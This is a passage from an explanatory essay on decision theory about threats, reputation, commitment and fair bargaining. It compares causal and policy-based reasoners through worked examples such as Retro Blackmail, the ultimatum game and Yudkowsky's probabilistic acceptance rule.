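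A target that always refuses thus loses at most 17 × 100 = 1,700, no matter how many threateners there are, while one that always pays loses 100,000 over 10,000 rounds. If the chance of stubbornness starts at one in a million, the limit is 34 refusals, or a loss of 3,400. A causal reasoner that puts enough weight on the future therefore does better by refusing every threat than by paying every time. With a limit of 1,700, any d above about 0.994 guarantees this.

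### Where reputation stops working

A reputation is worth at most the sum of the later payments it prevents. At d = 0.95 and P = 10, this is 190. Refusing also saves the current payment of 10, so the causal reasoner refuses only if the damage is less than 200. A threatener that can do 1,000 of damage collects its 10 unless d is above 0.99. If refusing would destroy the target, it has no later rounds to protect, so it pays however often it has refused before. A rival that knows this has a reason to wait until it can make one very large threat.

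A foreseeable end to the interactions has a similar effect. Arbital discusses central banks, which want markets to believe that they won't rescue reckless banks, but find a rescue convenient when one is about to fail. A rescue makes other banks expect the same. The central bank will continue indefinitely, but the director who orders the rescue may have retired by the time those expectations matter.

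Reputation also depends on other people seeing what the target did. Milgrom and Roberts name this as a condition for any reputation, along with uncertainty about the other player. If threateners don't know whom they are dealing with, as with the anonymous responders in the ultimatum game, a refusal protects everyone in the target's position a little but hardly helps the target itself. Someone who moves often between communities benefits less from a good reputation, while many copies of one AI system might constantly use a single shared reputation. Secrecy can also tempt the target to give in, because if it can pay without anyone finding out, it saves 90 and keeps its record.

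News of what the target did may also be unreliable. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that under fairly general conditions a player whose actions others observe imperfectly can't keep a false reputation forever. Suppose that reports of whether the target paid are wrong 10% of the time, and that threateners are 99.9% sure the target is stubborn. If they hear that it paid, they will still be about 99.1% sure, because the report could easily be wrong. An ordinary causal reasoner would rather accept that small loss of reputation than lose 100, so it sometimes pays. Over time, threateners learn from these payments that it isn't stubborn, though it can benefit from the reputation for a long time first.

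### When the threatener is patient too

Fudenberg and Levine's argument relies on opponents who play only once. A threatener that plays repeatedly has its own reputation to protect. Carrying out the threat costs it 5, but if this secures payments of 10 in every later round, it is worthwhile for any d above one third. The threatener may then not need a machine to make its threat credible.

The folk theorem shows that if players are patient enough, almost any division of the gains can be an equilibrium of an endlessly repeated game, provided each player gets more than the other could force it down to. In equilibrium, the target might pay 10 in every round, or the threatener might never make a threat.

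Arbital gives the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets nothing. One player announces that it will cooperate in two rounds out of three as long as the other always cooperates, and that it will otherwise defect forever. The other player gets 4 every three rounds by going along with this and 3 by refusing, so a causal reasoner that believes the announcement goes along with it, and the announcer gets 7.

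Kreps and Wilson analysed what happens when each side thinks the other might be stubborn. The result is a game of chicken in which both sides keep fighting, each hoping the other will give up first. Here, another round of fighting costs the target 90 more than paying and costs the threatener 5. The winner gains 10 for each remaining round.

With these figures, their formula heavily favours the threatener. Suppose each side thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the other is stubborn. A stubborn threatener makes and carries out threats even against a target that is sure to refuse. An ordinary target then gives in to the first threat more than 99% of the time. To hold its ground, it would need the threatener to believe beforehand that the target was 68% likely to be stubborn. Reputation helps the target so little because it loses much more from a fight than the threatener does.

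Kreps and Wilson acknowledge that these results depend heavily on what players suspect. They expect that a theorist could get almost any outcome in a long game by choosing the players' initial doubts cleverly, and they say that game theory offers no way to decide which doubts to choose.

### Useful irrationality or sound policy?

In both 1982 models, an ordinary player benefits because others suspect it is stubborn. Kreps and Wilson's stubborn store likes price wars, and Milgrom and Roberts's follows a rule mechanically. On this reading, a reputation for refusing threats is a useful reputation for irrationality, and a causal reasoner that refuses is pretending to be irrational.

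Arbital proposes that people could instead have a reputation for following a sound decision theory. It suggests asking, "Is there a general algorithm that I want to have a reputation for using?" A policy-based agent that refuses threats because refusers receive fewer of them does not need to conceal its reasoning. It would also refuse the last threat in a series, or an anonymous one, if threateners could predict this well enough.

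The causal reasoner and the policy-based agent both refuse threats while many rounds remain, so a record of refusals is weaker evidence of commitment than it looks. In the table above, a store with five or more towns left would fight whether or not it was stubborn, so threateners learn nothing about its type from a fight at that stage. They learn which kind of target they face only when a causal reasoner no longer gains by imitating the policy-based agent, such as in the last few rounds.

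A defender of CDT can reply that the theory already counts reputation as one of an act's effects. If no one will ever learn of a refusal, it can't improve anyone's opinion of the target, and losing 100 to avoid paying 10 looks like a mistake even for an agent with an excellent policy. Arbital concedes that the policy-based theories written down so far would still give in to a threatener clever enough to commit to punishing every response except surrender.

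But the two kinds of reputation differ in what happens once threateners learn the target's true disposition. If threateners become certain that a target is a causal reasoner, and all know that the others are certain too, Selten's argument applies again and the target gives in at every round of a series with a known end. If they become certain that a target refuses as a matter of policy, those who threaten only for profit have no reason to threaten it.

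## Can a causal reasoner protect itself by changing its own rules?

A causal reasoner can protect itself from a single large threat by binding itself beforehand, even though reputation can't help it there. Suppose it expects one threat next week, with the usual figures. If it does nothing, the threatener will foresee that it will pay, and the reasoner will lose P = 10. If it binds itself to refuse and the threatener finds out, the threatener could only lose K = 5 by threatening, so no threat comes. Binding itself causes the threatener to expect a refusal, and a causal reasoner counts that effect. It would therefore pay anything under 10 for a device that binds it and lets the threatener know.

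The device is worth less if the threat might come anyway, for instance because the threatener never hears about the device. If the threat still comes with probability x, a bound reasoner loses 100x on average, so binding is worth 10 − 100x. That is 5 when x is 5%, and 0 when x is 10%.

An AI system that can edit its own code could rewrite its decision rule, whereas people have to rely on contracts, agents and missing steering wheels to bind themselves. Soares and Fallenstein describe a causal system that is about to be copied and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy, with the payoffs of the repeated game in the previous section. If the system keeps its rule, both copies will defect and it will get 1. If it first rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, the copy will inherit the new rule and each will get 2, so it makes the change.

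Suppose instead that the system doesn't edit itself before the copying, but each copy can edit itself afterward. Neither does, because each reasons that its own edit can't affect the other and that becoming a cooperator would lower its payoff by 1 whatever the other does. The system's goals are the same before and after the copying, but a single edit can change both players only if it is made before.

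### Son-of-CDT

The new rule has to cover more than one prisoner's dilemma. According to Soares and Fallenstein, a causal reasoner would choose a successor that always does what would have looked best at the moment of the change, judged by causal effects. Supporters of the policy-based theories call this successor Son-of-CDT. It acts much like a policy-based agent towards people whose predictions the change could still influence, and like an ordinary causal reasoner towards everyone else.

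In Newcomb's problem, a causal reasoner that rewrites its own rules will take one box or both, depending on when it does so. In Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's mind at 7 a.m., and the agent chooses at 8. A causal reasoner that rewrites itself at 6 becomes a one-boxer, because the predictor will then predict this and fill the opaque box. If it rewrites itself at 7:30, its successor takes both boxes, because the predictor has already made its prediction.

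The same thing happens with threats. Suppose a rival copies the agent's code on Monday, the agent modifies itself on Tuesday, and the rival's threat arrives on Wednesday. The rival never looks at the code again.

On Tuesday, the agent considers a rule of refusing everyone. Let q be the probability that the rival, having studied Monday's copy, will make the threat. Nothing the agent does on Tuesday can change q. A rule of refusing this rival would lose 100q on average, and a rule of paying it would lose 10q. The agent therefore makes an exception for anyone relying on Monday's copy. The rival can predict this by running the copy forward through Tuesday, so it makes the threat and collects 10.

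| What the rival relies on | Can Tuesday's change affect the forecast? | The successor's rule | The agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's copy only | No | Pay | 10 |
| Monday's copy, checked against the new code on Wednesday | Yes | Refuse | 0 |
| Wednesday's code only | Yes | Refuse | 0 |

By the causal reasoner's estimate, becoming a full policy-based agent on Tuesday could only turn a loss of 10 into a loss of 100. Rivals threaten such agents less often, but this rival won't see the new agent.

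The dates matter only because they usually show what the change can influence. If a rival makes its forecast on Thursday from general statistics about AI systems, without examining this one, Tuesday's change can't affect that forecast either, so the successor would pay this rival too.

The successor also has to know which kind of rival it faces. Suppose it can't tell, and a share m of rivals rely on old information and will make threats regardless, while the rest check the current code. Refusing everyone loses an average of 100 × m per rival. Paying everyone loses 10 per rival, because all of them then make threats. The agent should therefore choose to refuse everyone if m is below 10%, and to pay everyone if m is above 10%. If it could sometimes tell the rivals apart and paid only those with old information, the others would gain by pretending that their information was old too.

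Supporters of the policy-based theories find the cut-off arbitrary because it exists only as a result of the theory the agent started with. A causal reasoner can reply that the cut-off marks the limit of what it could still influence when it chose its successor. Either way, the earlier such an agent changes its rules, the fewer rivals will be relying on information from before the change, so it has a reason to act soon.

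### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein argue that a blackmailer could exploit this cut-off, and that a causal reasoner would not choose a successor that could stop him. Their example, Retro Blackmail, is a variant of the case with the stock-trading system and the virus.

As before, the virus would do $150 million of damage to each side unless the system pays $100 million, and the risk-averse researcher releases it only if he is confident of payment. This time, he predicts the system's response from a copy of its original source code. After he obtains the copy, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the system can install a patch that would make it refuse to pay. Both know all of this, and the researcher allows for the patch in his prediction.

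The system's payoffs, in millions of dollars, are:

| | Researcher holds back | Researcher releases the virus |
|---|---|---|
| System installs the patch | 0 | −150 |
| System declines the patch | 0 | −100 |

The researcher's prediction rests on the old code, so the causal system treats whether he releases the virus as beyond its control. Declining is just as good if he holds back and $50 million better if he releases it, so the system declines. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects $100 million.

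The system might even pay to avoid the patch. If it is certain the researcher will predict that it declines, the patch would increase its loss from $100 million to $150 million, so it would be willing to spend $49 million to keep its old rules. If it thought the chance of this prediction was only 50%, it would spend up to $25 million.

A policy-based system installs the patch. It reasons that the version of itself the researcher is studying will face the same choice and decide the same way, so he will predict a refusal and leave the virus alone.

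Installing the patch earlier doesn't help the causal system. Even if it did so on the day it was switched on, before anyone had stolen its code, it would expect future blackmailers to work from the original code, which is older than any change it can make. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that CDT will pay, as will any procedure a causal reasoner would adopt in its place. The variant of CDT that chooses policies refuses in the ordinary virus case but also pays here.

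This conclusion assumes that the researcher won't look at the current code. If he were going to check it before releasing the virus, the patch would cause him to hold back, so a causal system would install it. He therefore does better by not checking, as long as the system knows he won't, just as the man on the hill did better with a broken radio. But a risk-averse researcher would want to check, and he may find it hard to convince the system that he won't.

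The people who write the original code are also better placed than the system. Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT recommends building agents that refuse blackmail. If causal designers build in refusal from the start, anyone who reads a stolen copy of the original code will see an agent that refuses. Retro Blackmail is therefore a problem for a system that begins as a causal reasoner and has to improve itself.

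### Does it matter which theory an agent starts with?

If a causal reasoner would turn itself into something that refuses most threats, it might not matter much which theory it starts with. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* takes this view. (LessWrong is the forum where much of the policy-based work developed.) According to the post, everyone agrees that you should, if you can, commit in advance to refusing a blackmailer who predicts your response. It suggests that the policy-based theories are really about commitment, and so aren't rivals to CDT.

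Others draw the opposite lesson, that if causal reasoners keep turning themselves into agents that act as the policy-based theories advise, this is a reason to prefer those theories to CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a functional decision theorist wouldn't want to switch to CDT even while holding a blackmail letter. As far as they know, their theory never recommends its own replacement in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what an agent would do and not on how it reaches its decisions.

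Anthony DiGiovanni argues against this in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, although he is sympathetic to taking one box. He has seen no good argument that agents who take one box would end up with more resources, because a causal reasoner can commit to resisting exploitation, or to taking one box in problems it expects to face, without giving up CDT. Similarly, someone whose resolve to be bold in a job interview leaves them unable to be shy has not reasoned badly during the interview, since being shy was no longer an option.

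In a reply to a commenter, DiGiovanni adds that the benefit to an agent comes from others observing it and then acting in ways that are good for it. An agent gets no such benefit from acting as it would have promised to act if nobody could have learned of the promise before making their own choice.

The difference shows in a case called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicted you would pay on tails. Before he makes his prediction, binding yourself to pay is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so a causal reasoner that could bind itself would do so. But if it first hears of the arrangement when he asks for the $100, it keeps its money, while an updateless agent pays. The commenter thought that causal reasoners would commit in advance to paying in all such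 cases, or else do worse than agents that pay anyway. DiGiovanni thinks that paying without ever having had a chance to commit is simply a cost, and that competition would select against it.

The philosopher Paul Weirich states a similar condition in his work on coordination, that a commitment influences others only if they discover it. He adds that they may discover it from what they already know about the players. Discovery of that kind is little help to a causal reasoner. If a rival has already inferred, without observing it, that the reasoner will bind itself, then binding itself would change nothing, so the reasoner has no reason to do it. A rival who sees this won't make the inference.

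Commitments are much more useful if agents can read each other's code before acting. DiGiovanni cites a program proposed by the economist Preston McAfee, which cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. With the payoffs above, a causal reasoner whose opponent has submitted this program gets 2 by submitting the same program and at most 1 by submitting anything else. Because each program responds to the other's code, two causal reasoners can cooperate in a game played only once.

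Whether training would favour the policy-based theories is also uncertain. DiGiovanni cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They found that, under some assumptions, methods that learn the value of each action can settle only on policies that take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

The two sides agree about rivals who look at the agent as it is now. They disagree about cases like Retro Blackmail, where the agent can no longer influence what the rival knows. In Retro Blackmail, the policy-based system does better if the researcher predicts it correctly, and loses $150 million if he wrongly expects it to pay.

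### The simulation argument

A causal reasoner may still have a reason to refuse after a rival has copied its code, if it can't be sure that the rival has finished predicting what it will do. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study this possibility in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by running a simulation of the agent. The simulated agent sees the same two boxes and has the same thoughts, so an agent facing the boxes can't tell whether it is the simulated agent or the real one. If it is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000. If it is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. If it gives each possibility a 50% chance, taking one box is better by

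0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

This is ordinary causal reasoning, and it assumes only that the simulated agent cares about what the real one receives. Even a 0.1% chance of being simulated would be just about enough.

The argument can also work if the predictor is often wrong. Cooper and colleagues consider one who is right 75% of the time. He might toss a coin, filling the box at random on heads, and on tails simulating the agent and using its choice as his prediction. Philosophers disagree about how the agent should estimate its chance of being in a simulation. One method gives heads and tails equal weight and splits the chance of tails between the real and simulated agents, so the chance of being simulated is one in four. Another, called thirding, counts the expected number of agents in each situation, so the chance is one in three. The agent takes one box under both methods.

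Cooper and colleagues rely on a general form of thirding because, with it, a causal reasoner would always be content to keep following the best policy. But a causal reasoner can also be content to keep following a worse one.

Suppose a threatener simulates the target's response and makes the threat only if the simulated target pays. A target that expects to refuse has no reason to change. If it paid in the simulation, the threatener would make a real threat, and the real target would refuse and lose 100. A target that expects to pay has no reason to change either. When it sees a threat, it is equally likely to be simulated or real. Refusing would save it 10 if it is simulated, but would lose it 90 more than paying would if it is real. Refusing is therefore worse by 40 on average, so it keeps paying.

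With these figures, the simulation argument justifies refusing for a causal reasoner that already refuses, but not for one that pays. It would justify refusing for the payer only if the demand were more than half the damage. At a demand of 60, refusing would save 60 in the simulation and in reality would cost only 40 more than paying.

One of the paper's own examples, a prisoner's dilemma between twins who think alike, has the same problem. Three policies pass the causal test: always defecting, cooperating about 36% of the time, and cooperating about 88% of the time. The third is the best of all possible policies, and the second is the worst.

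In Retro Blackmail the demand is two-thirds of the damage, so the argument does better. Suppose the researcher predicts the system by running its old code and simulating the offer of the patch. A system that expects to decline the patch should think it equally likely that it is the simulated version or the real one. Installing the patch saves $100 million if the system is simulated and costs $50 million if it is real, an average gain of $25 million, so the system installs it. This goes against the claim that a causal reasoner's successors must always pay, as long as the researcher does run the code and the system takes seriously the possibility that it is simulated.

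A predictor might not use a simulation at all, and Cooper and colleagues mention one who works from the agent's genes. The agent can't affect this prediction by binding itself after birth, and it is hard to see how it could suspect that it is a genetic test. They suggest that an agent might nevertheless identify with anything that it believes will act exactly as it does. In their most general method, which doesn't involve simulations, the agent weights its chance of being some other decision-maker by how strongly that decision-maker's behaviour responds to the agent's policy. The mathematics works, but the agent needs a reason to hold such beliefs beyond the fact that they lead to good policies.

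The results also require that a small change in the agent's policy never makes the prediction jump. A threatener with K = 5 who can read the target's exact probability of paying breaks this condition, because it never makes a threat when the probability is just under one third and always makes one when it is just over. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems with such jumps, no reasonable beliefs about being simulated will lead a causal reasoner to accept the best policy. Beliefs are reasonable, roughly, if the agent gives some probability to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that never arises.

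The guarantee also requires that when agents choose at random, each choice is independent of the others. It would fail, for instance, if two simulations shared the same coin toss.

Finally, the agent must be unable to rule out that it is the other party. Cooper and colleagues give the example of twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear shoes of different colours. If each is certain which twin she is, the argument gives her no reason to cooperate. They therefore allow an agent to assign some probability to being in a situation that looks different from the one it sees. This is a demanding assumption, since each twin can see the colour of her own shoes.

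## What would a reasoner that refuses unfair demands do instead?

An agent known to refuse bad offers still has to decide which offers are bad. Refusing everything below a very high figure works against a causal reasoner, but it fails when the other side is just as stubborn. Yudkowsky proposes accepting unfair offers some of the time, but too rarely for anyone to profit by making them.

### Holding out for $9

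Suppose the proposer in the $10 ultimatum game is a causal reasoner, the responder is a policy-based agent, and each can read the other's code. The proposer will work out how the responder would answer every offer from $1 to $9, then make the offer that keeps the most money for itself. The responder can therefore anticipate this search when choosing its rule.

A simple agent of this kind would look for a proof that some rule earns it $10, then $9, and so on down. It finds no proof for $10, because the proposer would gain nothing by offering that much. But a rule of refusing anything below $9 earns $9, since the proposer would rather keep $1 than nothing. A policy-based responder can get this result without the contract with a friend that the earlier responder needed, because the proposer can see that it will follow its rule.

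| Proposer | Responder | Proposer gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Causal | $9 | $1 |
| Causal | Policy-based | $1 | $9 |
| Policy-based | Causal | $9 | $1 |
| Policy-based | Policy-based | ? | ? |

### When both sides hold out

The last row is hard to fill in. A policy-based proposer can see that responders insist on $9 only because proposers give in. He would do better to follow a rule of never offering more than $1, if the responder adapted to it. But the responder is counting on him to adapt instead, and if both keep to their rules, they get nothing.

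Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, discusses a similar mistake in games where the players choose at the same time. The mistake is to rate each strategy by how well it would do if the opponent foresaw it and gave his best response. In chicken, Ada would rate swerving at −1 and going straight at +1, because Ben would swerve if he foresaw her going straight. Ben would reason the same way, so both would go straight and get −10.

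Gibbard traces the mistake to confusing two readings of "if". Suppose Ada believes that she is rational and that Ben can work out what a rational driver does. She can then accept that if she is going to drive straight, Ben expects her to. It doesn't follow that if she were to drive straight, he would have expected it. Gibbard compares her to someone who is always right at arithmetic and has won prizes of $58 and $67, which he can collect only by ticking the correct total. If he is going to tick $130, then $130 is the correct total, but ticking it wouldn't make it correct.

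A supporter of the policy-based theories can reply that Ben would have expected it if he had worked from an accurate model of Ada's reasoning. That is how the responder gets $9 from a causal proposer. But two players can't always predict each other. Gibbard shows why with two robots playing a game from Ghana, in which one player tries to land on the same foot as the other, and the other tries to land on a different foot. If each robot could predict the other in time, the first would always match and the second would always avoid a match, which is impossible. So at least one must fail to predict the other in time, even if it can read the other's whole program.

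### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Yudkowsky starts from the responder's view of a fair split. Suppose she thinks $5 each is fair, perhaps because it is the Shapley value, which divides a joint gain according to each party's average contribution. She accepts any offer of $5 or more.

She has two reasons not to use a simple cut-off for lower offers. If she always accepted them, a proposer who knew this would never offer $5. If she always refused them, two people who disagreed by a single cent about what was fair would get nothing. She therefore accepts an offer of x dollars, where x is less than 5, with a probability just under

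5 / (10 − x)

The responder accepts an unfair offer with a probability slightly below the proposer's fair share divided by what he would keep. If he offers $4, he would keep $6, so she accepts slightly less than 5/6 of the time. *Probabilistic Negotiation* gives the same figure, adapted from a story by Yudkowsky in which children divide 12 sweets. If she accepts 83% of the time, she averages $3.32 and the proposer averages $4.98, compared with the $5 he would have had by making a fair offer.

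A simpler rule is to accept an offer of x dollars with probability x/10. The table compares the two rules, using the exact limit of Yudkowsky's formula.

| Offer | Yudkowsky's rule: accepts | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Simpler rule: accepts | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 50% | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| $4 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 | 40% | $2.40 | $1.60 |
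| $3 | 71% | $5.00 | $2.14 | 30% | $2.10 | $0.90 |
| $2 | 63% | $5.00 | $1.25 | 20% | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| $1 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 | 10% | $0.90 | $0.10 |

Under both rules, the proposer does best by offering $5. But the simpler rule wastes far more money, and the responder refuses even a fair offer half the time. Yudkowsky's rule is close to the most forgiving one that gives the proposer no reason to offer less. It has to be just under the limit because at the limit the proposer would earn $5 on average however little he offered, and would have no reason to be fair.

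A proposer can protect himself in the same way from a responder who accepts nothing below $9. Yudkowsky suggests that he might offer her $5, or offer $9 half the time and $1 otherwise. With the second policy she would average $4.50, less than if she were willing to accept $5.

If everyone follows such rules and most people think $5 is fair, nobody gains by having an unusual idea of fairness. A responder who thinks she deserves $6 would accept $5 just under 4/5 of the time and average about $4. One who thinks she deserves only $4 would get offers of $4 from anyone who knew this.

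A causal responder wouldn't follow Yudkowsky's rule without a binding device. Once she has been offered $4, accepting for certain gets her $4, while accepting with probability 5/6 gets her only $3.33 on average.

### Paying threateners some of the time

The same method works for threats. With P = 10 and K = 5, a threat is profitable only if the target pays more than a third of the time. If the target pays 30% of the time, the threatener loses 0.5 on average (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5). If a threat comes anyway, the target loses 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 100 = 73 on average, which is less than the 100 it would lose by always refusing but much more than the 10 it would lose by paying.

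The right probability of paying depends on the threatener's payoffs, not on the damage to the target. If the threatener loses 200 by carrying out the threat, the target can pay 95% of the time and still make the threat unprofitable, with an average loss of only 14.5. If the threatener loses almost nothing, the target can hardly ever pay without making the threat profitable.

In chicken, suppose Ben thinks the fair result is 0 each, and Ada has thrown out her steering wheel. She gets +1 if he swerves and −10 if he doesn't, so he should swerve just under 10/11 of the time so that her average is below 0. If he swerves 90% of the time, she averages −0.1 and would have done better to keep her wheel. Ben averages −1.9, compared with −1 if he always swerved and −10 if he never did.

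To use this method, the target must know roughly what the threatener could gain and lose. If it knows only that K is between 2 and 20, it has to assume 2 and pay less than a sixth of the time. If it knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs, the only safe rule is never to pay. The target must also account for the threatener's other opportunities. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, gives the example of a buyer of paperclips who gets an unfairly low price but may buy only half as many. If he can get the same offer next door, the limit doesn't penalize him, because he can buy the full number for less in total.

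The target also has to know that it is facing a threat. A landlord who evicts tenants for not paying rent can let the flat to someone who will pay, so he would want to evict them even if doing so influenced nobody's behaviour. By Schelling's definition he is giving a warning rather than making a threat, and a tenant who paid the rent only 30% of the time would lose the flat.

### Repeated offers

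Yudkowsky's rule assumes that a refusal ends the bargaining. If the proposer can make another offer, and the responder judges each offer separately, he can exploit her by opening with $1 and adding a dollar after each refusal until he reaches $5. She will probably accept an offer below $5. Working back from the last offer gives an average of $8.33 for him and $1.67 for her.

She could decide that after one refusal she will accept nothing less than $5. He would then open by offering her $1, offer $5 if she refused, and average $7.22. As long as he can still get $5 after a refusal, he has a reason to offer less first if there is any chance she will accept it.

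She could instead make every refusal final and turn down even a fair second offer. Or she could refuse all his early offers while explaining her rule, and apply the probabilities only to his last one. But people also come back with better offers for honest reasons. A seller may have tried to sell elsewhere and done worse than he expected, or either side may have learned something about the goods. If the responder can't tell such a seller from one who is testing her, she has to either turn down some good deals or let herself be exploited.

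### Disagreeing about what is fair

Yudkowsky says that nobody has derived his solution from a formal decision theory. It also needs a separate standard of fairness. In his 2013 post, he assumes a "magical" definition of a fair outcome and asks how an agent should use it. An even split is an obvious standard for money, but it is less clear what counts as even when two agents want different things. Doubling all of an agent's utilities doesn't change its behavior, so there is no natural unit for comparing its gains with another agent's.

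When the two sides' ideas of fairness differ slightly, the responder usually accepts, but when they differ a lot, the rule costs almost as much as flat refusal. Suppose each side thinks it deserves $6. The proposer offers $4, keeping $6, and the responder accepts just under two-thirds of the time, so that he expects slightly less than the $4 she thinks he deserves. Both get nothing about a third of the time. If each side thinks it deserves $9, she refuses his offer of $1 about 89% of the time.

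If the reasoner lowered her standard of fairness whenever proposers kept making low offers, fewer deals would fail. But proposers who knew this would have a reason to keep their offers low.

The 2013 post has an earlier version of the idea that doesn't use chance. Two agents play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over four rounds, each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. Suppose the other agent will defect in one round and cooperate in the other three, provided you cooperate in all four. You would get 9 and it would get 14. Yudkowsky says to refuse, even though 9 is more than the 8 you would get from mutual defection, because agents who can predict that you would accept will never offer you anything better.

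But he would accept a bargain that gave you 10 and the other agent 11. Both of you would do worse than the fair result, so the other agent gains nothing by insisting on its own idea of fairness. Each side can prepare a list of such bargains, each a little worse for both, and they can settle on one that appears on both lists.

Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on bargaining, suggested in reply that each side should get what the other thinks it deserves. If each claims $6 of the $10, each gets $4 and they waste only $2. Under the probabilistic rule, the proposer would average about $4 and the responder only $2.67. The weakness of Armstrong's version is that the proposer could threaten the responder at no cost to himself. If he claims $9 instead of $6, he still gets $4, but her share falls to $1.

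Yudkowsky's version deliberately wastes a little more so that each side loses by claiming more. Armstrong had already proved that no bargaining method can always reach an efficient result without sometimes giving people a reason to lie about what they want.

Another approach is to make failed bargains less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The surrogate goals described earlier are an example. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) studied agents that act through programs able to read one another. If the agents' demands clash, the programs can look for an outcome that both agents prefer to a fight. In their version, no agent ends up worse off than if it had given in completely to the other's demand.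 In the example where both sides claim $6, each would get at least $4.

DiGiovanni (2026) points out in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that this doesn't require the parties to agree on what is fair. But if a clash does less damage, each side may demand more. In an earlier example of his, one AI system expects another to back down to avoid a damaging fight, so it refuses to join a scheme that would make fights milder and give the other system less reason to back down. The other system could promise not to ask for more than it would have without the scheme, but it would be hard to prove what it would have asked for.

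### Rivals who commit without knowing the rule

All these rules discourage unfair demands only if the other side takes them into account before deciding what to demand. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni describes a "Fair Policy" of committing to a fair demand and refusing unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. He argues that this policy solves the problem of bargaining only if one of two conditions holds, and he finds neither plausible.

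Nearly everyone who bargains over high stakes might adopt the Fair Policy. They may have to commit before they can talk to each other, so this would require them to reason so similarly that if one chose the policy, the others would too. DiGiovanni doubts that even agents with the same decision theory would reason this similarly. They might model the situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts. There is also no single best way to bargain that they would all discover, because the best way depends on whom they expect to meet.

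The other possibility is that the rival adapts its policy to yours. DiGiovanni asks why you should expect this when you are refusing to adapt yours to the rival's.

A threatener that commits before it learns your policy can only rely on its beliefs about agents in general. Suppose it thinks that 5% of targets always pay and that the rest follow the rule above and pay 30% of the time. It gains 10 from each target in the first group and loses an average of 0.5 on each of the others. Its average gain per threat is 0.5 − 0.475 = 0.025, so threatening everyone is barely worthwhile. Someone who follows the rule perfectly will therefore still receive threats and lose 73 on average each time.

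The target could allow for this by paying less often. If the targets who aren't sure to pay did so 10% of the time, the threatener would need about 26% of all targets to be sure payers for threats to be worthwhile. If they never paid, it would need a third. But their average loss from each threat that still came would rise to 91 in the first case and 100 in the second.

Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the ultimatum game. If you accept $3 offers 70% of the time, a proposer who knows this averages $4.90 by offering $3, so he would rather offer you $5. But if more than one in 14 responders are "doves" who accept $3 offers 90% of the time, he does better by offering $3 to everyone. Yudkowsky suggests this may be why people refuse low offers more often than his rule requires. In the student experiment, an offer of $3 earned the proposer only $3.15 on average.

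One commenter on DiGiovanni's post replied that an agent can avoid demanding too much without thinking like its rival. It might read the rival's code and see that the rival would refuse, or it might have learned that most agents accept only a roughly fair split. DiGiovanni agreed that both possibilities are important, but he noted that if a commitment to refuse high demands gives the other side a reason to ask for less, a commitment to a high demand likewise gives the other side a reason to accept it.

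### The threatener's version of the argument

Threateners can also use the argument for ignoring threats. In the table, the threatener can predict perfectly whether a target will pay, and its payoff is listed first.

| | Target refuses everyone | Target pays if it believes the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener threatens only those who will pay | 0, 0 | +10, −10 |
| Threatener threatens everyone | −5, −100 | +10, −10 |

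Two combinations of strategies are Nash equilibria. In the one at the top left, the target will refuse regardless, so the threatener does better to leave it alone. In the one at the bottom right, the threatener will threaten regardless, so the target does better to pay. A target that resolves to ignore threats is hoping the threatener will adapt, while a threatener that ignores this resolve is hoping the target will. If neither adapts, the threatener loses 5 and the target loses 100.

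The threatener's and target's positions aren't perfectly symmetrical. In the table, threatening everyone never earns the threatener more than threatening only those who will pay, and it loses 5 against a target that refuses. It does better only against targets that distinguish the two kinds of threatener and give in to the indiscriminate one. Targets might also agree among themselves to refuse. But the threatener loses far less than the target if neither backs down.

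Being updateless doesn't remove the problem. In DiGiovanni's example, two updateless drivers play chicken, and neither lets what it learns about the other's commitment weaken its position. They therefore choose as if at the same time, based only on their prior beliefs. With the payoffs used here, a driver does better to go straight if it thinks the other is less than 10% likely to do so. If Ada and Ben each put that chance at 5%, they both go straight and crash.

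DiGiovanni doesn't expect such clashes to be common. Fair demands are acceptable to more agents than unfair ones, which makes them safer, and he thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. But an agent that cares little about the damage from a fight, or is very confident that others will yield, could still find it worthwhile to demand more than its share.

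## What does refusal cost against someone who would have threatened anyway?

A driver who sees a boulder rolling towards her car should swerve, whatever her decision theory. A causal reasoner swerves because swerving is better than crashing. A policy-based agent swerves too, because boulders roll regardless of how drivers respond, so a policy of driving straight on wouldn't make them any rarer. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a field that yields an "unfair" amount of grain. Refusing the harvest would be pointless, since it wouldn't make the field yield more.

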